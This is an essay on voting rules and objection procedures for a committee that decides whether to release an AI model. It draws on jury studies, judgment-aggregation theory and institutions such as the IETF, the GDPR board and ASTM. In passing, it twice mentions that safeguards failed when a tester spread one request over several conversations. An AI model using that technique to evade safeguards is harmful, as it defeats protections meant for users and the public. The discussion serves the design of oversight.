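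If members can talk freely and honestly, they can pool their information through discussion without any special rule. Bouton and colleagues accept this, and suggest thinking of the *k*-veto rule as a formal substitute for discussion. The rule should help most when members are short of time or understand one another's fields poorly. Both may well be true of a committee of specialists reviewing a model a week before its launch.

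### How long the discussion lasts

In the voting experiments, each person knows one thing and can say it in a sentence. The evidence in a trial or a safety review takes hours to go through, and the number of votes required may affect how much of it people discuss. To study this, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington recruited people called for jury service in Massachusetts, showed them a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial, and had them deliberate in 69 juries of twelve (*Inside the Jury*, 1983). A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten, and the rest needed eight.

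| Votes needed for a verdict | Average length of deliberation |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 138 minutes |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes |

Juries that needed fewer votes for a verdict tended to stop soon after they had them. They also took their first vote earlier, and then argued for and against verdicts. Juries that had to be unanimous more often began with the evidence, trying to agree on what had happened before anybody committed to a verdict. They covered more of the testimony, and they corrected some mistakes about the facts and the judge's instructions after eight jurors already agreed, when a jury that needed only eight votes would have finished.

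People in small minorities spoke more when the majority needed their votes. When ten of twelve votes were enough for a verdict, as in the conviction of Evangelisto Ramos, ten jurors who agreed could wait for the other two to finish talking or stop them from speaking at all. Under majority rule, four members of the committee of seven who agree at the start of a meeting can do the same to the other three. A cybersecurity specialist among those three might spend a month on tests and never be asked about them.

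These results favour a high quota more than the voting models do. Because the researchers decided which rule each jury used, differences between the juries' members are unlikely to explain the results. But the verdicts differed much less than the discussions, so more thorough deliberation didn't obviously change the outcomes here. A longer discussion can also mean the majority is wearing down the last dissenter, who eventually votes with it because she wants to go home. A safety committee that recorded such a vote as a seventh approval would mislead anyone who took it as evidence.

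### Sincere dissent and hidden information

Disagreement can improve a decision even when the dissenter is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues showed this in an experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member received information that favored a weaker candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by combining what its members knew.

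Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement found the best candidate much more often, even when no member had favoured that candidate at the start, and more often still when one member had. It made little difference whether one member dissented or all three favoured different candidates. Disagreement helped mainly because members discussed the case more intensively, and partly because they focused less on facts that supported their first choice.

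A release decision can have the same structure. The cybersecurity specialist may know that a model can find a certain type of flaw, and the engineer may know that the company's servers have it. Neither fact is alarming alone. If both members arrive thinking the model is fine, they may never mention these facts.

The finding makes pivotal reasoning look worse. A doubter who approves because she assumes her colleagues know better withholds an objection and also deprives them of the disagreement that would have made them look again. Because the benefit comes from talking, she can provide it under any quota, as long as she speaks before the vote and the others can't end the discussion as soon as they have enough votes.

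Companies sometimes try to guarantee disagreement by appointing someone to argue the other side. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a person who really held a minority view with groups in which someone was told to play devil's advocate. There were three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate did.

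One plausible reason is that people don't have to change a devil's advocate's mind. They can treat her objections as an exercise that will end, whereas a sincere dissenter will still be unconvinced afterward. A company that assigns one committee member to oppose every release shouldn't expect her to have the same effect as a colleague who is actually worried, though she may still catch a mistake that everyone else missed.

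A veto can't create sincere dissent either, but it affects how others respond to it. If six members need the engineer's consent, they have to find out what is bothering her, whereas if they can outvote her, her influence depends on whether they are curious enough to ask. But a veto also raises the stakes of speaking up. A junior member may say "I'm uneasy about this result" when it would take up ten minutes of her colleagues' time, but keep quiet when it could stop a launch. Letting members vote against approval without blocking it should make it easier to voice that kind of unease, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

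### From students and jurors to specialists

The people in the voting experiments were mostly students playing for small sums, with no other reason to care about the question. A more serious difference from a safety committee is that the experimenters told them exactly how reliable everybody's evidence was, and everybody's was equally reliable. The engineer has to guess how reliable her colleagues' approvals are. If she overestimates how closely they read the test report, she will defer to them more than she should, and the committee will do worse than the theory predicts.

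Like committee members, jurors work through long and ambiguous evidence. But jurors are strangers with similar knowledge who decide one case and never meet again. Committee members have reputations with one another and with the company, and will sit together for the next model. That could make them more careful, since a member who raises false alarms loses credibility, or more timid, since a member who blocks a launch still has to work with the people who built the model. The mock juries can't show which effect is larger.

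The finding that groups tend to stop deliberating once they have enough votes is the most likely to apply to safety committees, since specialists are at least as busy as jurors. The findings on hidden information should also apply, because a company appoints specialists so that each will know things the others don't. The exact rates at which doubters approve are the least likely to apply, because they depend on reliabilities that nobody on a real committee can state.

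Evidence from working experts suggests that other rules can matter as much as the quota. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, decides by majority vote. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared what members said before and after 1993, when they learned that transcripts of their meetings would eventually be made public. The voting rule stayed the same, but members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

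## What do reasons add to a count of votes?

Whatever quota a committee uses, it also has to decide whether its members vote on the release itself or on the claims that would justify it. The two methods can give opposite results even if no member changes her mind.

Suppose a company asks three specialists to review a model. They agree that the model should be released only if three claims are all true: its dangerous capabilities are limited, its safeguards hold, and monitoring would catch failures. Each specialist doubts a different claim.

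| Reviewer | Capabilities are limited | Safeguards hold | Monitoring would catch failures | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons specialist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity specialist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Specialist in model behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 0–3 |

In premise-based voting, a group votes on each claim and derives its decision from the results, so these reviewers would approve a model that all three want to hold back. In conclusion-based voting, the group votes only on the release, so the reviewers would block the model even though a majority accepted every claim the release depended on. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

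List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe the same pattern with an example of three workers who own their company and may give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they could bear the loss. No worker believes all three, so they all vote against buying the guard.

### From courts to committees

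The dilemma comes from research on judges. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, observed that legal theorists wrote about judging as if one person did it alone, although appeal courts decide in panels. They also distinguished preferences from judgements. Neither of two friends is wrong if one prefers meat and the other fish, but if they disagree about which is healthier, at least one is wrong and both have a reason to think again. A vote on whether a model is safe expresses a judgement. If the engineer votes "no" without explaining why, her colleagues therefore have a reason to reconsider but don't know what to reconsider.

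Kornhauser and Sager's standard example is a lawsuit over a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge would hold the defendant liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports that the French mathematician Poisson had already noticed a similar problem in 1837, as had the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

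Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that the dilemma affects expert committees as much as courts, and that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution. A judge sitting alone never faces it, which Mongin thinks casts doubt on the belief that panels are wiser than single judges.

### Why no ordinary voting rule avoids the dilemma

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting would solve the problem. The rule had to work for any combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike, and treat all claims alike, so that if the same people support two claims, the group accepts both or neither. They proved that no such rule can guarantee that the group takes a position on every claim and never contradicts itself.

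For example, three members of the committee of seven might think that the safeguards hold and that monitoring works, while one trusts only the safeguards, one trusts only the monitoring, and two trust neither. Four members then believe that the safeguards hold, four believe that monitoring works, and four believe that at least one of the two fails. A rule that treats all members equally and all claims equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. The committee contradicts itself either way, since rejecting all three means holding that the safeguards fail, that monitoring fails, and that neither fails.

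To avoid this, a group has to give up one of the requirements. It could let one person settle any conflict, or hope that discussion brings opinions closer together. Majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can stand in a single line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The group's answers then match those of the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. But specialists who each worry about their own field are unlikely to line up this way. Premise-based voting gives up equal treatment of claims, because members' opinions about the release itself no longer count.

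Under a high quota, the group's answers may be incomplete, because a claim stays undecided when neither side has enough votes. List and Pettit report that for *k* connected questions, the accepted answers are always consistent if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. The three claims and the release make four questions, so each answer needs more than three quarters of the votes, or six out of seven. If six members accept each claim, only one member doubts each, so at most three members have a reason to reject the release, and rejecting it takes six votes.

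If any single member can veto a release, the committee gets the same result whether it votes on the claims or on the release, because anyone who doubts a claim also opposes the release. List and Pettit warn that groups that need near-agreement on everything would usually get nothing done. A release committee can still function, because a default applies to whatever it leaves undecided.

### Which method approves more unsafe models?

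The two methods can often conflict. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* reports that if a decision depends on two claims and all combinations of opinions are equally likely, the methods conflict about a quarter of the time in large groups. The rate can be higher with more claims. Suppose each of the seven members has a 75 per cent chance of accepting each of the three claims, independently. All three claims will have majority support 80 per cent of the time, but the release will have it only 33 per cent of the time. In the remaining 47 per cent of cases, the methods give opposite results.

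List explains that when a release depends on every claim being true, conclusion-based voting leads to fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful blocks than voting on each claim. Which method is more accurate depends on what the members are good at judging. When two claims are both true, someone who is right about each 65 per cent of the time will recognise that both are true only 42 per cent of the time. A large group of such people voting on the conclusion would reject almost everything, however safe, whereas voting on each claim would usually give the right answer.

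In List's opposite case, a space agency's board is assessing a shuttle, and the experts can often tell that something is wrong but not which component is at fault. Suppose exactly one of the three claims about an AI model is false. Each committee member has an 80 per cent chance of sensing a problem, made up of a 40 per cent chance of blaming the right claim and a 20 per cent chance of blaming each of the others. A majority vote on the release approves this unsafe model 3.3 per cent of the time. Premise-based voting approves it 64 per cent of the time, because the objections are usually too scattered for four members to object to the same claim.

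In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) conclude that neither method is always better for factual questions. They add that someone can accept every claim and still be right to reject the conclusion. A member who is 90 per cent sure of each of three independent claims should be only 73 per cent sure that all three are true, so three "yes" votes on the claims would conceal her doubt about the release. If she approves only when the risk is below 10 per cent, she needs to be about 96.5 per cent sure of each claim.

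Premise-based voting becomes the more cautious method if the company argues that any one of its protections would be enough. Suppose one reviewer trusts only the limits on the model's capabilities, another only the safeguards, and the third only the monitoring. All three approve the release, but each protection would fail a separate vote two to one, so premise-based voting would block the model. A committee worried about wrongful approvals could require a release to pass under both methods.

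Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that when the two methods conflict in a case, judges should discuss matters such as how serious the consequences are, then hold a "metavote" on which method to use. If a release committee did this, each member would already know which method gave the result she wanted, so a company would do better to choose the method before the review.

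### The same vote with different doubts

When a release passes by four votes to three, you can't tell from the count whether the three objectors share one doubt or have three unrelated ones. This can make a large difference to the chance that the model is unsafe. Suppose the model is safe only if three claims are all true, and each has a 3.5 per cent chance of being false before the review. The model then has about a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Anyone able to judge a claim is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the model is unsafe after a four-to-three vote. In the right-hand column, only one specialist can judge each claim, and she is among those who doubt it.

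| The three objectors | All seven members can judge every claim | Only one specialist can judge each claim |
|---|---|---|
| All doubt the same claim | 0.9% | 14% |
| Each doubts a different claim | 0.01% | 33% |

If everyone can judge every claim, a shared doubt is more worrying than three unrelated ones, because six colleagues contradict each unrelated doubt. If only one specialist can judge each claim, her colleagues' approvals provide no evidence about it, as in the earlier pathogen example. Three unrelated doubts are then more worrying, because the model is unsafe if any of them is correct. With a 10 per cent cut-off, the committee should approve the release in both cases on the left and block it in both cases on the right. To find out which case they are in, members have to ask one another what they doubt and how they know.

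A stated objection also gives the company something to work on. If the cybersecurity specialist says that the safeguards failed when a tester spread one request over several conversations, engineers can try to fix the fault and someone else can repeat the test. She can also say in advance what evidence would satisfy her, such as a set number of failed attempts by outside testers to get past the safeguards. One experiment might resolve a doubt that three members share, but three unrelated doubts would probably need three.

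However, the voting method can give members a reason to misreport their doubts. List describes a university committee that grants tenure only for excellence in both teaching and research. A member who thinks the candidate is weak only in research could also vote against her teaching to make sure she is turned down. The three reviewers of the AI model could do the same by rejecting all three claims. This would block the release, as all three want, but the company would waste time on faults that most of them didn't believe existed. If they voted only on the release and recorded their doubts separately, none of them would need to invent a doubt to block it.

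### Justifying a decision to the people it affects

Reasons provide useful information, but many political theorists also think that a decision without them wrongs the people it binds. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the American philosopher Joshua Cohen argues that a decision is legitimate only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Both require reasons that other people could accept, as public reason does, so an explanation that satisfies only the company's managers would not be enough.

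Most people affected by a release will never meet the committee, so if they hear only that it voted five to two, they can't tell whether the five considered their interests. They can examine and dispute the majority's reasons if they also hear that outside testers failed to defeat the safeguards and that the company can withdraw the model within an hour. A patient who could have used a blocked model also deserves reasons from the member who blocked it. Cohen's and Habermas's arguments therefore support requiring reasons from members who approve a release as well as from those who object.

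Biale and Liveriero, in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, hold that deliberation is valuable because people give reasons, rather than because of the quality of the results. This is hard to accept for a safety approval, as is the view that a fair procedure is enough.

According to Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, people now widely accept that arguments should matter more than numbers, but deliberation and democracy often conflict. The discursive dilemma is one example. Deliberative democrats say that reasons should decide, but Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that this could mean either discussing the claims and then voting on the conclusion, or voting on the claims and accepting whatever follows. He says that deliberative democrats "cannot sit on the fence", and he prefers the second option because a group can then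 be expected to stand by reasons that its members had a chance to contest.

A group's past judgements also constrain its later ones. In List and Pettit's example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June. In September, it can't consider cuts to other spending as if it had never made those promises. Similarly, a committee might block one model because the company would monitor only 1 per cent of conversations, and then consider another with the same monitoring. An objector who asks what has changed has much more to point to if the committee recorded its reason for the first decision as well as the votes.

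But consistency can also lead a committee to a bad decision. The three reviewers could accept one claim in spring, another in summer and the third in autumn, each by two votes to one. To stay consistent, they would then have to approve a release that they all oppose. List and Pettit note that a group can restore consistency by giving up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. The reviewers should therefore treat their unanimous opposition as a reason to reopen one of the claims.

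In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), the political theorist Jon Elster compared the closed convention that drafted the American constitution in Philadelphia with the French assembly that met in public from 1789. An audience makes it embarrassing to argue openly from self-interest, so people present their aims as good for everyone. Elster called the result the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who has appealed to a general principle may have to accept it later when it goes against her. At an AI company, an executive who says a delay is unnecessary because outside testers found nothing will have a harder time dismissing the same testers when they do find something.

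Elster also saw a drawback to publicity: speakers play to the audience and find it hard to back down. This fits the change at the Federal Open Market Committee after 1993. A release committee could discuss a model in private and then publish its agreed reasons and any dissent. Members could change their minds during the meeting without embarrassment, though outsiders would have to trust that the published reasons were the real ones.

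### Objections to requiring reasons

People don't always know why they believe something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. A committee member who dislikes the launch team might likewise find a technical objection and believe it was her reason all along. A member who wants the launch bonus could do the same with a reason to approve.

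A reviewer's reason for voting against approval can be correct whatever her motive for giving it. If she says that testers tried to misuse the model only in English, her colleagues can check the test log. The greater problem is that fixing the fault she named may not change her vote. If she has said beforehand what result would satisfy her, her colleagues will at least notice when she gets that result and then raises a new objection. She will have to explain the new objection, and she may have a good explanation, since tests can reveal new faults.

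Requiring reasons can also favour people who are good at presenting them. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argues in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some people are more likely to be heard because they speak in the calm, general terms that others regard as reasonable. The team that wants to release a model may also have dozens of engineers to write its case, while the public's representative has only her evenings to write hers. The company could reduce this gap, but not remove it, by giving objectors staff, time and access to the tests, and by accepting a plain statement of the problem. A veto that requires no reasons protects an inarticulate member better than one that requires them, but it protects a careless or self-interested member equally well.

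Some sound judgements are hard to put into words. Kornhauser and Sager acknowledge that experience can give someone a well-founded conviction that she can't fully defend. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire officer who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein questioned him and found that the fire had been too hot and too quiet for the small kitchen fire it appeared to be, because its source was in the basement. If the officer had had to justify his order first, the crew might have died. But his account also suggests that patient questioning can bring out reasons an expert didn't know she had.

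Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical about intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people have been able to learn from feedback. A cybersecurity specialist who has investigated hundreds of break-ins may meet that standard for familiar kinds of attack. Nobody has comparable experience of AI models causing catastrophes. In List's shuttle case, however, requiring each expert to name the faulty part would have silenced people who were right that something was wrong. A committee could respond to an unexplained worry with a short delay and further tests, without letting it block the model indefinitely.

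Even complete and honest reasons may not settle the decision, since members who agree about a model's risks and benefits can still weigh them differently. List adds that a group sometimes doesn't need to agree on reasons. Legislators can all vote to protect a forest, some for its beauty and others for its medicinal plants, and trying to agree on one official reason might divide them. Agreement to release a model is less reassuring if each member relies on a protection that her colleagues think is broken.

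Cohen accepts that people who sincerely look for reasons everyone can share may fail to find them, and he expects them to then vote by some form of majority rule. Habermas regards a majority decision as a pause in a continuing discussion, because the people who lost can keep arguing and may win later. The chance of winning later gives the three objectors a good reason to accept defeat if the company can withdraw the model should they turn out to be right, but a much weaker reason if the company is about to publish the model's weights.

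## Who judges whether an objection is good enough to block?

Suppose the committee of seven lets any member block a release if she gives a good reason. The cybersecurity specialist objects that the safeguards fail when a tester spreads one request over several conversations, and the other six don't think this is serious. If those six decide whether her reason is good enough, they can dismiss it with the same votes that would have approved the release, so she can raise an objection but can't block the release on her own. If nobody decides, she can block it by giving any reason at all.

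Institutions can limit which objections block a release in four ways, and they often combine them. An admissibility test can require an objection to name a harm and some evidence, whether or not the objection is right. Someone outside the group can judge the objection's merits. The group can judge the merits itself but require more votes to dismiss an objection than to approve a release. Or the objection can lapse after a fixed time.

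The best judge depends on whether the objector's colleagues can follow her argument. Suppose she votes to uphold her own objection. Suppose also that each colleague who understands it judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, as does an outside expert, while each colleague who doesn't understand it upholds it 20 per cent of the time, whether or not it is sound.

| Who can dismiss the objection | Sound objections upheld if colleagues understand | Sound objections upheld if they don't | Unsound objections upheld |
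|---|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 7 members | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Any 5 of 7 members | 99.8% | 34% | 34% |
| Any 6 of 7 members | 99.99% | 74% | 74% |
| One outside expert | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Colleagues who understand the objection judge it better as a group than an outside expert does, even when they decide by simple majority. If they don't understand it, they uphold sound and unsound objections equally often, and raising the quota for overruling only makes them uphold more of both. In that case, it is worth finding an outside expert, but the group may not realize it needs one because its members may be sure they understand the objection.

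Several institutions have had to decide who judges objections. Their procedures range from a right to demand an answer to something close to a veto.

### Forcing the majority to respond

*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) examines rules that let a minority change something, which a veto does not. One fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a roll-call vote, which puts each member's position on record. In the House of Representatives, the minority on a committee can call witnesses to a hearing. Under the Seven Member Rule, a minority of certain committees can require the executive branch to hand over information.

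None of these rules lets the minority win the final vote. Vermeule argues that they benefit the whole institution by letting a minority make the majority answer for its decision in public. The majority can reverse whatever the minority has done, but he replies that other rules and norms can protect the minority's decision, or that an institution can keep such rules for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing information. If any two members of the committee of seven could have a test report published, the other five couldn't make it secret again. A right to put a release back on the agenda would be much less useful, because the five could approve it again within minutes.

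Under a well-known rule of this kind, four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case, which ordinarily guarantees the person who brought it full written and oral argument. But *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025) points out that five justices can dismiss any case at any time, even if the other four object. The minority's right therefore depends on the majority respecting it. Majorities can also try to abolish such rights. Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule* reports that congressional leaders have been targeting the Seven Member Rule, which Democrats had used while in the minority.

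American rules on animal research give a similar power to any one member of a review committee. Under section 2.31 of the federal animal welfare regulations, a research institution's committee must include a veterinarian and someone with no other connection to the institution. Every member receives a list of proposed studies and can, without giving a reason, require the full committee to review any of them. If nobody asks for a full review, the chair can leave the study to a single qualified member, who may approve it, require changes or send it to the full committee. If someone does, the study needs a majority at a meeting with a quorum.

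The objector can therefore block approval by the quick route but not by the slow one. The regulation sets no deadline for the meeting, so her objection also delays the decision until the next one. An AI company could use the same rule for small updates to a model already in use. One specialist could approve an update alone unless another member asked for it to go to all seven. This would save the other six members' time on most updates. A member who noticed something odd could have it discussed without having to prove anything first, though the majority would then judge her reasons.

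### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal members, and therefore no list of people entitled to vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how this is supposed to work. Anyone can raise a technical objection. The group's chair then judges whether the others have really considered it and either answered it or found it too small a problem to stop the work. If so, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees.

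The number of people on each side doesn't settle whether there is consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred people say that a protocol is ready, while a few object that it will congest the network and can't slow down when that happens. Nobody answers the objection, so there is no consensus. In another, half a dozen experts consider one member's elegant new algorithm but decide to keep the familiar one because it is less risky. The new algorithm's proposer recruits a hundred people, some from his company's sales and marketing department, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick thinks the chair may still declare consensus for the familiar algorithm, although he calls the case the hardest a chair could face.

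According to an older IETF document, 51 per cent of a group was not rough consensus and 99 per cent was better than rough. Resnick argues that no percentage can determine consensus. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, partly because nobody can count hums exactly. The chair uses the hum to decide where to start the discussion.

Resnick also wants chairs to distinguish people who dislike a design from people who think it won't work. If a chair asks whether everyone is happy with a design, people will object because they prefer another. The chair should instead ask whether anyone can't live with it, since those who speak up are then more likely to think it won't work, and then ask them why. The engineer on a release committee may think a model's safeguards are clumsy and still be able to live with them.

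Under rough consensus, an objection can stand even after the objector stops pressing it, unlike a veto or a jury holdout's vote. Someone who says "do what you want" because she is tired hasn't agreed, and the group still has to deal with the problem she raised. If two people each drop an objection in return for the other doing so, the group still has to deal with both problems.

The chair uses technical judgement to decide whether an objection has been adequately answered. Resnick requires that the objector be given a reasoned explanation. The objector can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground. But Resnick sets no time limit, and his document describes principles, which he admits many IETF practices don't live up to, without prescribing a procedure. At a company whose leadership appoints the chair, as OpenAI's does for its advisory group, the person judging the objections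 would depend on the executives who wanted the release.

### Medicines in the European Union

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several EU countries can have one country assess it and ask the others to accept the result. Under Article 29 of Directive 2001/83/EC, another country can refuse to accept the assessment on the ground of a "potential serious risk to public health". The refusing country must send the company and the other countries a detailed statement of its reasons. The European Commission's 2006 guidelines define such a risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. The objector therefore has to address how likely and how serious the harm is, and how people will use the medicine.

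When a country objects, the member states judge the objection together rather than leaving it to that country. Their coordination group has 60 days to reach agreement. If it fails, a scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency has another 60 days to give an opinion, although it can pause that period while the company prepares explanations. If the committee can't reach consensus, its opinion states the majority's position along with the dissenters' positions and reasons. The European Commission then makes a decision that binds every country involved, including the one that objected.

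While this goes on, countries that accept the assessment can authorise the medicine if the company asks them to. The objection delays sales in the country that raised it, but patients elsewhere needn't wait, so a mistaken objection does less harm. This works because a medicine can be on sale in Denmark and not in Britain. A company could limit an AI model to certain countries only if it hadn't published the weights.

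In *Synthon* (case C-452/06), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a country's refusal of a medicine without using the procedure. Synthon had a Danish authorisation for a generic version of the antidepressant paroxetine and asked the United Kingdom, then a member state, to recognise it. The UK refused because the product contained a different salt of the drug from the original, which under British policy meant the two weren't similar enough. In October 2008 the Court ruled that a country could refuse recognition only because of a risk to public health. It also found the breach serious enough to make the UK liable for damages.

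*Synthon* concerned an earlier wording of the directive, but the principle still applies. A limited list of grounds restrains objectors only if somebody can enforce it. A release committee that allowed vetoes only on biological grounds would need a way to deal with a biologist who blocked a model because she disliked its price.

### How ten regulators changed the Facebook decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sends every unresolved objection to an outside judge. When a company handles personal data in many countries, the regulator where it has its main EU office leads the investigation. Under Article 60, this lead regulator sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". Under Article 4(24), the objection must concern whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed action complies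 with it. It must also clearly show how significant a risk the draft poses to people's fundamental rights and freedoms or, where relevant, to the free flow of data within the EU.

The lead authority can accept the objection and circulate a revised draft, which gives the other regulators two more weeks to object. Otherwise, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national regulators. It must do this even if it considers the objection irrelevant or unreasoned, so it can't dismiss an objection to its own draft on those grounds.

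Article 65 gives the Board one month, or two in complex cases, to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority can decide within two further weeks, and the chair breaks a tie. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's. Unlike the committee of seven, the Board has no default outcome that lets a group of objectors win by refusing to agree.

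The Board first decides whether an objection is admissible, then whether it succeeds on the merits. In its first case under this procedure, Decision 01/2020 on Twitter, it rejected several objections because the objecting regulators hadn't clearly shown what risk the Irish draft decision posed. It accepted the argument that the proposed fine was too low, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had planned a fine of between €135,000 and €275,000, raised it to €450,000.

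Objections changed much more in the Facebook case. In May 2018, an Austrian user complained that the company had made people accept new terms of service and then treated those terms as its legal basis for using their data to personalise advertising. The Irish regulator led the case because Facebook's parent company, Meta, has its main EU office in Ireland. In its draft decision of October 2021, the regulator found that Facebook hadn't told users clearly enough what it was doing. But it accepted that a contract with users could in principle justify the processing, and it proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

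Ten of the 47 regulators concerned objected to parts of the draft, chiefly to the idea that Facebook could rely on the contract. They would have lost by a count of regulators, but the Board agreed with them in Binding Decision 3/2022, adopted on 5 December 2022. The Irish regulator then had to find that Facebook had no valid legal basis for the advertising. It fined Meta €210 million, about six times the top of the range it had proposed, and gave the company three months to comply.

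The other 37 regulators had let the draft pass but hadn't voted for the Irish view. Once the ten had put their reasons to the Board, enough of the others agreed with them, so the ten did not outvote the 37. Some of the 37 may not have examined the draft as closely, like committee members who approve a model outside their own fields.

Some independent evidence suggests that the ten were right. In July 2023, the Court of Justice also interpreted the contract exception narrowly, holding that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract. That ruling came in a separate dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (case C-252/21).

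The procedure's formal steps add up to about four months, but fourteen months passed between the draft and the Board's decision because the GDPR doesn't limit how long a lead authority can try to settle a dispute before referring it. The disputed advertising stayed in place during the delay, which worked against the objectors, who wanted a stricter decision. In a company's release committee, a slow judge would help the objector, because the product would stay unreleased until the dispute was settled.

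An outside judge can also order more than the people it overrules think it should. The Board told the Irish regulator to open a new investigation into Facebook's handling of sensitive data. The regulator sued, arguing that the Board had no power to do this. In January 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed its case (joined cases T-70/23, T-84/23 and T-111/23). A company that let an outside panel judge objections would need to say whether the panel could only uphold or dismiss them, or could also order new tests.

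### Two thirds to dismiss

ASTM International, an American organisation that publishes technical standards for materials and products, lets an objector's colleagues judge her reasons but makes it hard to dismiss them. ASTM's regulations require a written statement with every negative vote. Any member can cast one, and the committee must deal with it. According to ASTM's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026), a set of training slides, each company or other interest has only one official vote, but the committee gives negatives from members without an official vote the same consideration.

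A draft standard goes first to a subcommittee, where it needs two thirds of the votes cast, and then to the main committee, where it needs 90 per cent. At both stages, at least 60 per cent of official voters must return their ballots. Even if the draft gets enough votes, it can't proceed until the subcommittee has resolved every negative vote. The voter can withdraw her objection, perhaps in return for clearer wording. Otherwise, someone must propose a motion that the objection is unrelated to the draft or "not persuasive", explain why, and win two thirds of the votes cast. If the motion fails or nobody proposes one, the draft comes off the ballot.

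When the negative vote comes at the main committee stage, the subcommittee considers it first, and the main committee must then confirm any dismissal by two thirds as well. The objection stands unless both committees dismiss it. In every other procedure described here, an objector can stop a proposal for good only if someone else agrees with her.

On the committee of seven, a two-thirds majority takes five votes, so if the cybersecurity specialist objects, she needs two colleagues to vote with her to sustain the objection. A three-member veto would require the same number, but here members vote on whether the objection deserves an answer, not on whether to approve the release. A colleague who would have voted for the release can still agree that someone should repeat the test. ASTM's other threshold, 90 per cent, wouldn't suit so small a group. Six votes of seven is only 86 per cent, so any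 member could block the decision without persuading anyone else.

ASTM also has an outside check, but only on procedure. When a main committee has dismissed an objection, the file goes to the nine-member Committee on Standards, which hears appeals about whether the main committee followed the rules, but not technical appeals. If two thirds of the experts misunderstood an objection but followed every step, the Committee on Standards won't correct them.

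Each ballot lasts at least 30 days, and the regulations set no time limit for resolving a dispute. But a committee must review each existing standard within five years, and ASTM withdraws any standard that has not been reapproved by the end of its eighth year. An objection can therefore block a new standard or, if the committee hasn't resolved it by that deadline, remove an existing one. The same could happen with a model approval that expires unless the committee renews it.

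### Vague, repeated and bad-faith objections

| Procedure | Who may object | What the objector must state | Who rules, and by what quota | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court docket | Any four of nine justices can have a case heard | Nothing | Five justices can dismiss the case | No fixed limit |
| US animal research | Any committee member | Nothing | Majority of those at a meeting with a quorum | No fixed limit |
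| IETF | Any participant | A technical reason | The group's chair, subject to appeal | No fixed limit |
| EU medicines | Any member state asked to accept the assessment | Detailed reasons showing a potential serious risk to public health | The Commission, after a scientific opinion by consensus or majority | 60 days for talks and 60 for the opinion, then the Commission's decision |
| GDPR | Any regulator concerned | A clear demonstration of the risks the draft poses | The Board, by two thirds, or later by simple majority | Four weeks to object; up to two and a half months for the Board |
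| ASTM | Any member | A written statement | Two thirds of votes cast can dismiss, in the subcommittee and the main committee | Ballots of at least 30 days; no overall limit |

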